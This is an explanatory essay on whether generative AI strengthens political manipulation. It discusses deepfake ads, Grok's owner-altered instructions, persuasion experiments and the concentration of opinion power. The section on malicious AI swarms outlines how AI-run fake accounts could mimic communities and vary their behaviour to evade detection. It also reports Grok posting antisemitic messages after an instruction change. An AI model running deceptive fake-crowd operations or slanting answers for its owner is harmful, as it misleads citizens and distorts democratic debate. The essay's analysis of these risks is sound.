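# Generative AI and the Manipulation of Citizens: Political Synthetic Media and the Control of Public Opinion

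## The fear of political manipulation by AI and the terms it uses

*Generative AI* is software that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to instructions. A campaign worker can ask it for twenty versions of a fundraising email, or for a picture of a crowd that never gathered. *Large language models* (LLMs) produce text, having learned from huge amounts of it how to continue a piece of writing. A *chatbot* such as ChatGPT is an LLM set up for conversation. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, some researchers, politicians and voters have feared that parties, campaigns and governments will use such tools to manipulate citizens. Others fear that the few companies and states that control the tools could come to dominate public opinion.

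A case from Texas illustrates the fear of AI in political campaigns. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the US Senate, released an 85-second online advertisement against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate. A man with Talarico's face and voice looks into the camera and reads out old social media posts. The posts are real, but the footage of Talarico reading them is fake (PolitiFact, 2026). The figure also praises the posts, with remarks such as "So true, so true" in the NRSC's own transcript. In *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, the CNN reporter Dale found no evidence that Talarico ever made these comments. The words "AI GENERATED" stay on screen for almost the whole advertisement, mostly in small, faint type in a bottom corner. The NRSC defended the video as a way to show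 Talarico reading his own words. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected in *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections* that voters have no realistic way to tell such footage from real video.

The Talarico video is a *deepfake*, which means it shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. Deepfakes are a kind of *synthetic media*, a term that covers all images, sound, video and text made or altered with generative AI, whether or not the maker meant to deceive. Synthetic media also includes material that hardly anybody objects to, such as a campaign poster with an AI-drawn sunrise.

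Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a good example of why people fear that owners will manipulate a chatbot's political answers. In June 2025 Musk publicly complained that Grok was parroting the "legacy media" in an answer about political violence in the United States. Early in July xAI changed the instructions it places before every conversation, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic messages on the social network X, and xAI deleted the added line. xAI publishes these instructions on a site for programmers, but users do not see them when they ask Grok a question.

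Musk's company was using what media scholars call *opinion power*, the ability to influence how individuals and the public form their opinions. Newspaper editors use it when they choose what goes on the front page. A chatbot's owner has it to the extent that people ask the chatbot political questions, and so far a minority do. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), about four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information, but only 13% use them to get news.

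### What people expect

In *Anticipating impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) asked residents of the European Union to write short stories about the future of generative AI in the news, instead of giving them a list of risks to tick. This method, called scenario-writing, is meant to collect plausible futures rather than predict what will happen. It draws on people with different experience, including laypeople whom expert panels leave out.

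The researchers used the survey platform Prolific to recruit 52 news consumers, 52 technology developers and 52 content creators, including journalists, marketing writers and creative writers. The participants wrote 156 scenarios between 3 August and 10 September 2023. Each first read a briefing on what generative AI can and cannot do. Scenarios had to be at least 1,000 characters long, and the researchers disabled pasting so that nobody could copy one from a chatbot. They paid each participant £11 and promised a £2 bonus for the best tenth of the scenarios, judged on how creative, specific, believable and plausible they were.

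The researchers then removed 20 stories that had nothing to do with news or generative AI, and another 17 that looked machine-written. A story looked machine-written if it met at least two of four criteria: a detection program rated it as probably AI-generated, the writer took under 20 minutes, the writer read the instructions in under two minutes, or the text resembled what ChatGPT produced when given the same task. This left 119 stories, 35 from news consumers, 43 from developers and 41 from content creators. Two researchers independently coded the same 30 stories, marking every passage that described a harm and naming the harm. They merged their lists, and one of them coded the rest. The final scheme had ten themes and fifty specific harms.

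Nearly every story described declining news quality, and job losses and politics were also among the most common themes. Writers in all three groups described fake news, often during an election or a war, and in many of their stories a political actor spreads it to control how citizens behave. In one news consumer's story, a character wonders "what world was this where people can manipulate videos to this extent?" Some stories describe old or illiterate people as easy victims, and some speculate about changed election results. Polish participants wrote about Russia's war against Ukraine.

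The villains in these plots were frequently right-wing or populist parties. *Populism* sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite, and it occurs on both the left and the right. A left-wing populist might say that bankers have robbed working families, and a right-wing populist that judges and journalists have betrayed the nation. Kieslich and colleagues report "right-wing and/or populist" actors as a single category, so their result does not distinguish suspicion of populists from suspicion of the right.

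In some stories, one actor gains an *opinion monopoly*, opinion power so concentrated that rival views can no longer effectively reach or sway the public. Only news consumers wrote about this. News consumers and developers described manipulation as a distinct harm, but content creators did not. With about 40 people in each group, these differences may be due to chance.

The study is good evidence that people connect AI, fake news and populist campaigns without being prompted by a questionnaire, but not of how likely these events are or whether the fake news in the stories would change anyone's mind. The researchers were looking for negative impacts and rewarded creativity, and a story about a clever manipulator is easier to write than one in which a fake video has no effect. They also published no counts for the individual harms, so it is unclear how often "frequently" means. The participants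 were fluent in English, mostly white and well educated, with an average age between 30 and 35 in each group, and they wrote less than a year after ChatGPT came out. Kieslich and colleagues say that the likelihood and severity of the harms still need to be rated.

After the story came a question about law. The draft of the EU's AI Act contained a duty to disclose when content comes from generative AI, and the researchers asked whether such a duty would change the scenario. They sorted the free-text answers into seven categories, of which these three are the most informative:

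| Expected effect of a disclosure duty | Content creators | Technology developers | News consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly effective | 13 (34%) | 17 (44%) | 13 (39%) |
| Partly effective | 7 (18%) | 7 (18%) | 9 (27%) |
| Not effective | 11 (29%) | 7 (18%) | 5 (15%) |

Supporters thought that labels would help readers weigh a text or video more carefully. Some people who were only partly convinced compared labels to the warnings on cigarette packs, which people stop noticing. Sceptics, who were most common among content creators, expected that readers would skip the labels, that nobody could enforce a duty to label, and that malicious actors would ignore it anyway. Demand for disclosure is much broader than confidence that it works. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 73.7% of 1,000 Americans surveyed in June 2026 said that a campaign should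 always disclose when it uses AI to write messages. People may want to know this even if knowing it doesn't protect anyone.

The worry is also widespread in larger surveys. In Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026), 85% of 1,591 US adults, including more than eight in ten regardless of party, thought it likely or very likely that AI-made political content would spread misleading information about the elections. But when asked to name the biggest threat to safe and secure elections, 26% chose misleading information, while 33% chose voter fraud. In January 2020, before today's AI tools existed, misleading information had led the list with 35%.

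In Europe, 87% of respondents to a 2026 Eurobarometer survey agreed that online manipulation threatens democratic processes, according to the European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026). The question grouped disinformation, foreign interference, AI-generated content and deepfakes together, so the share concerned about AI specifically is unknown. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) measures a separate concern, AI as a source of information, more precisely. Of 1,036 US adults interviewed in July and August 2026, 47% felt more concerned than excited about AI's future effect on how they get information, while 11% felt more excited. Only 9% were very or extremely confident that information from AI is reliable.

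### How researchers measure persuasion

*Persuasion* is any deliberate attempt to change beliefs or behaviour through communication. Researchers use randomised experiments to test whether an attempt works. Suppose they recruit 2,000 people and a computer randomly assigns each person to one of two groups. The treatment group talks with a chatbot that argues for a carbon tax, while the control group talks with the same chatbot about pets. Everyone then rates their support for the tax from 0 to 100. Because the groups were formed at random, they should be alike in age, party and everything else, apart from small chance differences. If their ratings differ clearly, the conversation about the tax is the reason.

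Say the treatment group averages 54 and the control group 50. The effect is the difference, 4 percentage points. How far can one trust it? That depends on how much people differ and how many took part. If individual answers have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread around the average) of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is

√(25²/1,000 + 25²/1,000) ≈ 1.1 points.

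The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 1.8 to 6.2 points, so an effect of zero is implausible. With only 100 people in each group, the same 4-point estimate would have an interval from about −3 to 11, too wide to show whether the effect was positive, negative or zero.

Some experiments measure an action instead of an opinion. If 30% of the control group and 33% of the treatment group sign a petition, the effect is 3 percentage points, or three extra signatures for every hundred people treated. A press release could also report this as "10% more signatures", which is correct but sounds larger.

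A voter whose support for a tax rises from 20 to 24 on an opinion scale still opposes it, so an average shift of 4 points does not mean that 4% of votes change. The average is the same whether everyone moves by 4 points or one person in ten moves by 40. In experiments, researchers pay participants to read or talk to the end, whereas most voters never see a given message. If a message moves those who see it by 4 points and reaches 5% of the electorate, the average shift across the electorate is 0.2 points, even before the other side replies or people forget.

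If the control group in a persuasion experiment receives no political message, the results show whether the AI persuades at all. To learn whether AI persuades better than older methods, researchers have to give the comparison group a leaflet by a human writer or a talk with a human canvasser. AI could have a large effect in the first kind of experiment and still persuade no better than an ordinary leaflet.

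The size of an effect doesn't show whether the influence was legitimate. Accurate figures on household costs and an invented quotation from a minister might each shift people's views by 4 points. A working definition of *manipulation* is influence that is wrong because of how it works on a person. The invented quotation qualifies on almost any account, though philosophers disagree about the exact test.

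### Four separate questions

Much of the dispute about AI and politics comes from running four questions together.

Records such as an advertisement, a set of instructions or a log of accounts can show whether political manipulation by AI happens. The Talarico video exists, and so did the line in Grok's instructions. The Marist question also concerns whether it happens, because it was about whether AI content will spread misleading information, not whether anyone will believe it.

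A video can reach millions of people without changing any votes, so views and public outrage are poor evidence of whether it worked. The release of the Talarico video, for example, does not by itself show that it influenced any Texans. The best evidence comes from experiments like those just described, though they have limits.

Whether a message is manipulative is partly a moral question, and evidence about its effects cannot settle it, because a manipulative message may fail and an honest argument may change many minds. In the Talarico case, the NRSC and its critics agreed on most of the facts. The NRSC could point to real posts and a label, while its critics could point to invented remarks and the fact that viewers were likely to miss the label.

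Whether AI manipulation concentrates power depends partly on who controls the tool. A tool that every party can use may leave the balance of power between them roughly unchanged, even if they all use it to deceive. But the owner of a popular chatbot can affect all its users at once by changing one line of its instructions, which rival parties cannot edit. How much power this gives the owner depends on how many people rely on the chatbot, how much its answers influence them, and how easily they can turn to another source.

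## The arguments that AI strengthens political manipulation, and the arguments that the fear is overstated

Both sides of this debate accept that political actors use generative AI to mislead people, but they disagree about how much it adds to what liars, advertisers and propagandists could do without it.

People who fear that AI strengthens political manipulation argue that a message is more likely to persuade if it fits the listener, offers evidence, answers her doubts and seems to have other people's support. This used to take human labour, so even a rich campaign could afford only a limited amount. Generative AI does the same work for almost nothing. They conclude that anyone willing to use it dishonestly can now manipulate more people, and do it better.

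Sceptics doubt that labour was ever the main obstacle. A propagandist also has to get people's attention and overcome what they already believe, and sceptics think AI helps little with either. Other views fall in between. Before the 2024 election, the US advocacy group Protect Democracy published *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse*, which describes AI as a "threat amplifier" that worsens existing dangers but is unlikely to add new kinds.

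Burtell and Woodside (2023) made an early version of the argument for alarm in *Artificial Influence*. An AI system could talk to millions of people at once, whereas a campaign volunteer can visit only one home at a time. Ideas would not have to spread from person to person, and Burtell and Woodside feared that public opinion might then shift faster than political institutions could handle. They also expected power to move towards whoever has the money, personal data and technical expertise to use persuasive AI. If the law kept businesses from using it, governments and criminals might gain power instead.

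### Cheap messages and scarce attention

Suppose a party wants to cut fuel tax. An LLM can write one appeal for a farmer who worries about diesel, another for a nurse who drives to night shifts, and so on for a thousand groups of voters. If a copywriter charged $500 per appeal, the full set would cost $500,000, which few campaigns would pay. An LLM makes it nearly free. Tailoring a message to what is known about its recipient is called *personalisation*, or microtargeting in campaigns. Campaigns may not even need a file on each voter, because LLMs can often guess from people's online posts where they live and what work they do.

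A party that writes its appeals with an LLM still has to get them in front of voters. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that the bottleneck is the cost of reaching people, and an LLM doesn't lower the price of a Facebook advertisement or make voters read it. If a campaign spends $50,000 on showing everyone the same appeal, having an LLM write it for free saves about 1%.

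Making political messages cheaper to write matters mainly if many tailored messages persuade better than one good general message. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a paper about elections, found little evidence that they do. In one experiment it cites, messages that GPT-4 tailored to individual readers were persuasive, but no more so than its general ones. Another found diminishing returns from targeting people by more than a few traits. Data on voters is also incomplete and soon out of date, and many voters dislike messages that seem to draw on too much personal information.

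Simon and Altay add that campaigns don't use all the targeting they already have. They cite a report from Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, which found that most US campaign teams in 2024 used AI for chores such as drafting emails. This is weak evidence about the future, because many staff lacked know-how that they can acquire.

### Who wants more misinformation?

Cheap writing has also led to the fear that AI will flood the internet with falsehoods. Simon and Altay break this fear down into three premises:

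1. AI increases the production of false information more than that of reliable information.
2. The false information reaches people and gets their attention.
3. It then persuades them, or at least makes political debate worse.

A main argument that the fear is overstated is that hardly anyone will see AI-generated falsehoods, even if people use AI to produce nothing else. The internet already holds more misinformation than anyone could read, most of it free, yet the average user sees very little. Most views come from a small group of very active users who look for it and who tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans. Someone who wants to read that officials rigged the last election can easily do so today, so a million more such articles would make little difference to them.

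The rest of the public mostly gets its news from a handful of familiar outlets, where these articles would not appear. AI can help those outlets too. People see far more reliable content than misinformation, so Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for misinformation to benefit more.

The argument from demand is convincing for anonymous articles on obscure websites, but less so where supply is short. Simon and Altay concede that AI content could have more influence on subjects about which little else circulates. An obscure local election might be one such subject.

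It also assumes that a falsehood has to attract human readers. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think its main audience is the software that collects training text for LLMs (*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, 2025, published in *Science* in 2026). A chatbot trained on the network's stories could repeat them to people who had asked an ordinary question and were not looking for propaganda.

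Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of the evidence about demand for misinformation comes from rich democracies with competing news outlets, so they cannot rule out larger harms elsewhere. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) have since extended the case for concern to democracy and development in Africa.

### Fabricated evidence

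A voter may dismiss a rumour that a candidate took a bribe, but believe it when she hears what sounds like the candidate's voice agreeing the price. Making such a recording used to take skill or a good impersonator, but with AI it takes minutes. People who worry about this conclude that a manipulator can now fake evidence for almost any lie.

Sceptics reply that manipulators rarely need realistic fakes. They can present an old photograph of a riot as yesterday's, slow down a video so that a politician sounds drunk, or just lie. Researchers call the crude edits *cheapfakes*. Photoshop has made better forgeries possible for decades, but propagandists often don't bother with them, because their audience cares more about the story than the quality of the forgery. Viewers also judge a video by its source. Simon and Altay argue that a poor video from an old smartphone will have much more impact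 if the BBC shares it than a high-quality video from an ordinary social media user.

But politicians and parties are trusted sources for their own supporters. The fake footage of James Talarico came from a national party committee. Simon and Altay would blame politicians who are willing to mislead, whatever tools they use. That may be fair, but the tools could still affect what such politicians can achieve. In a footnote, they also accept that polished fakes will replace some crude ones now that polished fakes are cheap to make. They leave open whether voters will find these more convincing or suspiciously perfect.

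### Conversation and the limits of campaigning

A leaflet about a carbon tax will probably fail to persuade a reader who is worried about her heating bill if it doesn't mention heating. A chatbot can ask what worries her and respond to that. Burtell and Woodside list further advantages that an AI system has over a human persuader. It can produce many possible replies and choose the one most likely to work, it doesn't get tired, and it can keep talking to people whom a human would find exhausting.

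Burtell and Woodside are especially worried about companion chatbots. Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot that some people use as a romantic partner, averaged 23 conversational turns per session in a study by its makers, compared with nine in text conversations between humans. Burtell and Woodside imagine a virtual partner that asks a user what she thought of a televised debate, then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one candidate. They also give reasons why AI may persuade less well than people do. It has no body language and no experience of its own, and many people distrust new technology, particularly if they distrust the company or government behind it.

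Human partners seldom change each other's political views either, according to the research that Simon and Altay review. Couples tend to agree about politics because people choose like-minded partners. When their views do grow closer, a shared change in circumstances, such as buying a house, may explain it better than argument. This is only indirect evidence about AI. Couples who agree from the start have little to persuade each other of, so studying them reveals little about a chatbot designed to change its user's mind.

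Canvassing is a closer comparison, because a canvasser can also listen and respond. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) analysed 49 field experiments (randomised experiments during real elections) on campaign contact and advertising in the United States. Forty came from earlier research, and they ran the other nine in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, which canvasses door to door. These nine increased the evidence on personal contact about tenfold. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election, though they had less evidence on online and television advertising.

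They explain this mainly by party labels. Shortly before a general election, voters have already heard most of what they care to know about the candidates, and most can decide whom to support from the label, so another visitor has little to add. These results cannot be due to campaigns cancelling out each other's persuasion, because a rival campaign does not know which voters the researchers picked at random and so cannot aim its reply at them alone.

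The same experiments also offer some support for the fear of AI manipulation. Contact persuaded voters in primaries and ballot measures, where no party label separates the options. It often persuaded them months before a general election too, although the effect faded by election day. Working America also found some voters who stayed persuadable to the end, by running experiments early in the campaign to see which kinds of people changed their minds and then concentrating on them. In a short summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) reported that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per hundred conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition.

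Few organisations can afford to run experiments in which human canvassers try to change voters' minds. AI could make the conversations cheap, but a campaign would still have to find out whose minds had changed. Clicks and likes show only who paid attention. Asking people how persuasive they found a message doesn't help much either, because they give higher ratings to messages they already agree with.

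None of these experiments tested a chatbot, and later research has shown that talking to one can shift political opinions. But Kalla and Broockman's results give good reason to doubt that an effect measured right after a paid conversation in spring would last until November.

### Fake crowds

Sceptics often point to Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran an *influence operation* on Twitter during the 2016 US election. An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion, usually while hiding who is behind it. On Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite the same figures but argue that the agency was limited by its reliance on human workers, who were expensive and slow to try new approaches, and that AI could remove these limits.

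One argument is that AI will strengthen political manipulation through *malicious AI swarms*. A swarm is a set of AI-controlled accounts that pursue a common goal with little human oversight. The accounts keep lasting identities and memories, vary what they post, adapt to people's reactions in real time and can work across several platforms. An operator might first have the swarm map a social network's communities and their beliefs. Each account would then join a community, pick up its slang and post at irregular hours. This would make the swarm hard to catch, because detection software generally looks for accounts that behave alike. Finally, the swarm would test many versions of a message and spread the ones that got the best response.

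The purpose of an AI swarm is to fake agreement. People often adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. A swarm can imitate those peers and so shift opinion without a good argument.

Suppose a woman reads 50 comments opposing a wind farm on her town's online forum and assumes that 50 neighbours wrote them. If one operator wrote 40 of them, she has heard from at most 11 people. Posing as many people also damages the wisdom of crowds. When people guess independently and their errors don't lean in one direction, the average of 100 guesses is typically off by a tenth as much as a single guess, but averaging 100 copies of one guess doesn't reduce the error at all.

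The swarm argument avoids two of the sceptics' strongest points. The operator doesn't have to buy advertisements to reach people, and the messages don't seem to come from a dubious source, because the accounts have spent months posing as ordinary members of the group.

A swarm still faces the problem of attention, since a new account starts without followers. Persistence alone may not help much. Simon and Altay cite an experiment that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. But voters knew that these were advertisements, whereas a swarm's posts would look like the opinions of neighbours. Simon and Altay also note that platforms have often detected and publicised large influence operations, though these cases don't show how many operations went undetected.

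Schroeder and colleagues say these harms are possible but depend on whether platforms reward coordinated posting. They infer the danger from separate abilities of AI systems and do not describe a complete swarm that anyone has used. Their article gives reason to watch for swarms but does not show that swarms are changing people's minds.

Some of the feared harms require no persuasion. Thousands of accounts could harass a journalist until she left public life, even if every reader disagreed with the abuse. An operator of fake accounts might even be pleased to be found out, because news of a fake crowd makes people suspicious of real ones. Users may then accuse real people of being bots, and their opponents can use the accusation to discredit them.

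### The liar's dividend

A politician recorded taking a bribe can claim that the recording is fake, and this sounds more plausible the more people hear about deepfakes. In 2019 the legal scholars Chesney and Citron named this advantage the *liar's dividend*. It can work even if nobody has made a fake.

During the 2024 US presidential campaign, a false rumour spread that Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, had faked photographs of a crowd. The supposed proof was that the side of her plane did not reflect any people. But thousands of people had been there, journalists had taken their own pictures, and the plane was angled away from the crowd, as the Atlantic Council (2024), a US think tank, explained.

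Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real scandals fake. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Most participants read about a real scandal involving a US politician, and some watched a video of it. The researchers then showed some participants a made-up response in which the politician claimed the story was fake. Others saw an apology, a simple denial or no response. Some versions of the false claim stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, while others blamed political opponents and urged supporters to rally round.

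Both versions of the claim increased support for the politician across party lines when people had read about the scandal, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. The claims mostly failed when people had seen the scandal on video. In one experiment, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain.

There is good evidence that politicians benefit from falsely calling true stories fake, but less evidence that AI is the reason. This lie worked at least as well as a simple denial, but not clearly better. The tactic is also older than today's AI tools, since Donald Trump was already questioning the "Access Hollywood" recording of his remarks about women in 2017. Simon and Altay therefore expect AI to give liars a marginal advantage at most, and think that people's trust in the politician matters more than the technology.

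The result for video is reassuring, but it may be out of date. Schiff and colleagues first submitted their paper in April 2022, before ChatGPT and before most people had seen a convincing AI-made video. Viewers may have rejected the politicians' excuse because faking a video still seemed difficult. If so, the excuse should become more believable as people learn how easy faking a video has become.

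Sceptics think that warnings about AI are themselves harmful. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at recognising false news but too ready to doubt true news. Telling people to be more suspicious of everything could therefore make their judgement worse. Voters who keep hearing that AI corrupts elections may also stop accepting honest results.

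The evidence that alarm does this is weak. In a US survey that Simon and Altay cite, people who followed more news about AI worried more about its role in elections, but the worry may have led them to follow the news. In a small German experiment, participants who watched one short deepfake rated all kinds of media as less credible, even after learning that it was fake. The researchers did not check whether the effect lasted. Schiff and colleagues generally found no loss of trust in the media when politicians dismissed true stories as fake. Simon and Altay expect the effects of alarm to be small, and they say the warnings may have helped to prevent damage in 2024.

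### Where the two sides part

Researchers could settle some of the disagreement with evidence, such as whether AI-run accounts reach people who are not looking for what they post. If platform data showed that these accounts had large followings among ordinary users, sceptics could no longer rely on the argument from demand. If a small fringe of users saw nearly all the posts, as in 2016, those who fear AI manipulation would have to explain why cheaper labour had not widened the audience. Platforms currently share too little data for outsiders to check.

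Researchers can more easily test whether conversation with AI changes votes. They could repeat Kalla and Broockman's experiments with a chatbot in place of the canvasser, let people ignore it, and ask whom they voted for. An effect of two or three percentage points that lasted until a general election would seriously weaken the sceptics' case. If there were no effect, that would suggest that party loyalty prevents chatbots, like human canvassers, from changing votes, although primaries and referendums would remain open to influence. An experiment on swarms would have to compare many fake voices with one voice making the same argument, because the theory depends on the number of apparent supporters. If Schiff and colleagues' video experiments gave a different result today, the liar's dividend would look much more like an AI problem.

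The two sides would still disagree on some points after all of these findings, because they measure harm differently. If a politician uses an AI-made video to spread a lie he would otherwise have told in a speech, a critic of AI may count the whole lie as harm done by AI, while a sceptic counts only the extra people the video convinced. Sceptics therefore rarely find long lists of political deepfakes impressive. They also focus mostly on whether AI changes election results, while Schroeder and colleagues worry as much about harassment driving people out of public life, which findings about votes don't measure.

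The two sides also disagree about how reliable a guide the past is. Sceptics cite decades of research in which mass persuasion mostly failed, and the 2024 elections, when the predicted disaster did not happen. Linzer and Harper (2025) warn in *Countdown to the Midterms* against mistaking that outcome for stability. Another uneventful election would strengthen the sceptics' case without settling it, because the case for alarm rests partly on abilities that AI systems are still gaining.

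Simon and Altay accept that overreacting to AI may do less harm in the long run than underreacting, but they worry that focusing on AI draws attention away from other threats. They think that purges of voter rolls, intimidation of election officials and attacks on journalists endanger elections more than AI does, and that politicians may find it convenient to talk about AI instead.

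## The argument that control of public opinion could concentrate in a few hands

Some people worry less about campaigns that use AI than about the companies that own chatbots and the governments with power over those companies. They fear that one of these companies could gain an opinion monopoly.

### Opinion power in broadcasting law

The term *opinion power* translates the German *Meinungsmacht*, and German history helps explain why lawyers there worry about it. *Media policies and regulatory practices*, a study of German media regulation, recounts that when the Western Allies rebuilt the West German media after the Second World War, they remembered how the Nazi state had controlled the media and used them for propaganda. The Allies wanted independent broadcasting that would carry a range of views.

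Private television, which arrived in the 1980s, added the danger that a single owner might dominate instead of the state. The phrase "dominant opinion power" goes back to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Fourth Broadcasting Case* (1986), a judgment on private broadcasting in Lower Saxony. According to the Media Ownership Monitor's *Legal Assessment* (2025), the Court regularly points out that bad developments in the media are hard to reverse, so lawmakers have to prevent them. One likely reason they are hard to reverse is that politicians hesitate to break up a company that can turn voters against them.

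Under a later German rule described in the legal newsletter IRIS, a company with more than 30% of television viewing counts as dominant in forming opinion, and regulators can go as far as withdrawing its licence. The KEK, a commission that monitors such concentration in private television, rejected a merger between the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1 and the newspaper publisher Axel Springer in 2006. The Media Ownership Monitor's *The legal framework of the media industry in Germany* cites this decision as a well-known example of the commission's work.

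A regulator can apply the 30% rule without showing that the owner slanted the news or changed anybody's mind, because the rule treats the capacity to do so as the danger. Anyone who judges AI by its measured effect on votes will find this unconvincing, since a power that is unused or ineffective has not hurt anyone yet. But if the Court is right about how hard media power is to undo, a regulator that waits for proof of harm may act too late.

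### From broadcasters to platforms and chatbots

Helberger, a legal scholar in Amsterdam who later worked on the scenario study with Kieslich and Diakopoulos, applied the idea to social media in *The Political Power of Platforms* (2020). Helberger argued that platforms such as Facebook, which had presented themselves as carriers of other people's speech, are political actors in their own right. Their opinion power comes more from the data they hold about their users and the algorithms that direct users' attention than from choosing what to print, as an editor's does.

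Platforms often sell this power to advertisers and political parties, but they also use it for themselves. Helberger cites, for example, Google, which tried to rouse its users against new copyright laws, and Uber and Airbnb, which mobilised their customers against regulation.

Helberger also describes a less direct influence, *systemic opinion power*, the power of a platform to make other players in a democracy dependent on it. A newspaper that reaches most of its readers through Facebook has to adapt to Facebook's rules, and may find it harder to act as a watchdog over the company. Political parties and governments come to depend on platforms in the same way. She thinks competition law deals with this dependence only to a limited degree, and *Dealing with Opinion Power in the Platform World* concludes that current media-concentration law does not apply to platforms at all.

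A chatbot's owner is more like a newspaper publisher than Facebook is, because the chatbot writes the answer. In *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal report for the German media regulators, Oster and Busch (2026) conclude that AI-generated answers generally count as the provider's own content, even when they draw on other people's articles.

### Market monopoly, opinion monopoly and uniform answers

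People who warn of an AI monopoly may mean any of three things. One is a market monopoly, in which one company makes nearly all the sales. Such a company could sell every chatbot subscription in a country and still have little power over public opinion if its customers only asked about homework and recipes.

An opinion monopoly can exist in a competitive market. Twenty newspapers can compete for readers while a censor makes them all print the government's account of a war. A censor could also make twenty competing chatbots give that account.

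AI products could give uniform answers without either kind of monopoly. In *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, Chaudhary and Penn (2024) discuss the risk of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many products spread the same perspective because they rest on the same underlying model. Models from competing companies might also give similar accounts of a strike, for example, because they were trained on much the same web pages. This uniformity could narrow public debate without giving anyone the power to direct it.

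An opinion monopoly does not require a chatbot to give everyone the same answer. A chatbot could tell a farmer that a candidate will raise the tax on diesel and tell a nurse that the same candidate will close hospitals. Both answers would damage the candidate.

Researchers can measure opinion power, at least for ordinary media. *Medienmonitor Schweiz 2024*, a study for the Swiss government (Thommen, Eichenberger and Sasso, 2025), assessed 181 media brands and ten media groups in national, regional and local markets. It found no danger of a monopoly by any single brand in 2024.

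### How a chatbot owner could gain control

*The Real Dangers of Generative AI* (Allen and Weyl, 2024), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes two opposite threats. In the first, *collapse*, AI-made deception overwhelms the information and identity checks on which elections depend, and chaos follows. The second is *singularity*, a word that usually refers to machines overtaking human intelligence. Allen and Weyl also use it for political and economic power concentrated in a company, a technical elite or an authoritarian state.

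The argument starts with the cost of building AI models. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards *natural monopoly*, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Suppose, with invented figures, that training a leading model costs $1 billion. A company with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while a rival with 10 million has to recover $100 from each to offer a model of the same quality, so the rival will probably lose its customers.

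Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of a later version of this study, gives an estimate of $650 million for training Google's Gemini, with the cost of the most advanced models doubling every six months. These figures are now old. Newcomers also had trouble getting data, since 79% of major US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, while Google, Microsoft and Meta already had huge collections. Korinek and Vipra also warned of *regulatory capture*, in which a company becomes powerful enough to shape the rules meant to restrain it.

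The Open Markets Institute, a US group that campaigns against monopolies, connects this economic argument to politics in *AI in the Public Interest* (2023). It says a handful of large technology companies are already positioned to control AI's future, partly by investing in smaller firms and partnering with them, and it lists distorted political debate among the likely harms. The institute wants regulators to block such deals and to treat cloud computing, the rented computers on which most AI runs, as a public utility.

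So far, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all compete to sell leading models, which limits how much any one of them can influence public opinion. This competition is only a partial safeguard, because the models still have few owners, who may share interests such as avoiding regulation.

*Open-weight* models are another possible way to avoid this concentration. Their makers publish the numbers that determine how the models behave, so others can download and modify them. Scott (2026) reports that a coalition of 25 companies and organisations called for wider use of such models in July 2026, and that more than 270 had signed the call by 3 August. Once somebody has downloaded a model, its maker can no longer secretly change that copy. But the copy keeps any slant the maker put in, and the user needs a computer powerful enough to run it. Most people will probably keep using an app that somebody else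 controls. The coalition's founders included Microsoft, Meta and the chip maker NVIDIA, so open weights may disperse control over models without reducing the power of the largest technology companies.

Allen and Weyl also argue that releasing models freely works against singularity but hastens collapse, because deceivers can download the models too. Keeping AI under tight central control has the opposite effect.

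Chatbots may also replace the habit of reading several sources. A traditional search engine returns a list of links, and a reader who clicks on three of them may find three points of view. An AI search engine often gives one written answer instead. Oster and Busch warn that users may then lose interest in the sources. Publishers that lose visitors lose the income that pays for journalism. Some may close, leaving readers with fewer places to check a chatbot's answers.

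Chaudhary and Penn quote the chief executive of NVIDIA, who expects a language model "on the front end of just about everything". Such models could then influence what people write as well as what they read. Calvet-Bademunt, a researcher at the think tank The Future of Free Speech, gives the example of Gemini steering Gmail users towards messages that favour certain viewpoints, while refusing to help with others.

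This part of the argument is mostly a forecast. Only 13% of US adults get news from chatbots, according to the Pew survey, and many of them presumably read or watch other news too. In Gultasli's interview *Prof. Allen*, Allen herself expects people to find personalised online content so unreliable that they fall back on people they know and trust. If she is right, a chatbot's owner would have trouble gaining an opinion monopoly, but trustworthy news would also be harder to share widely.

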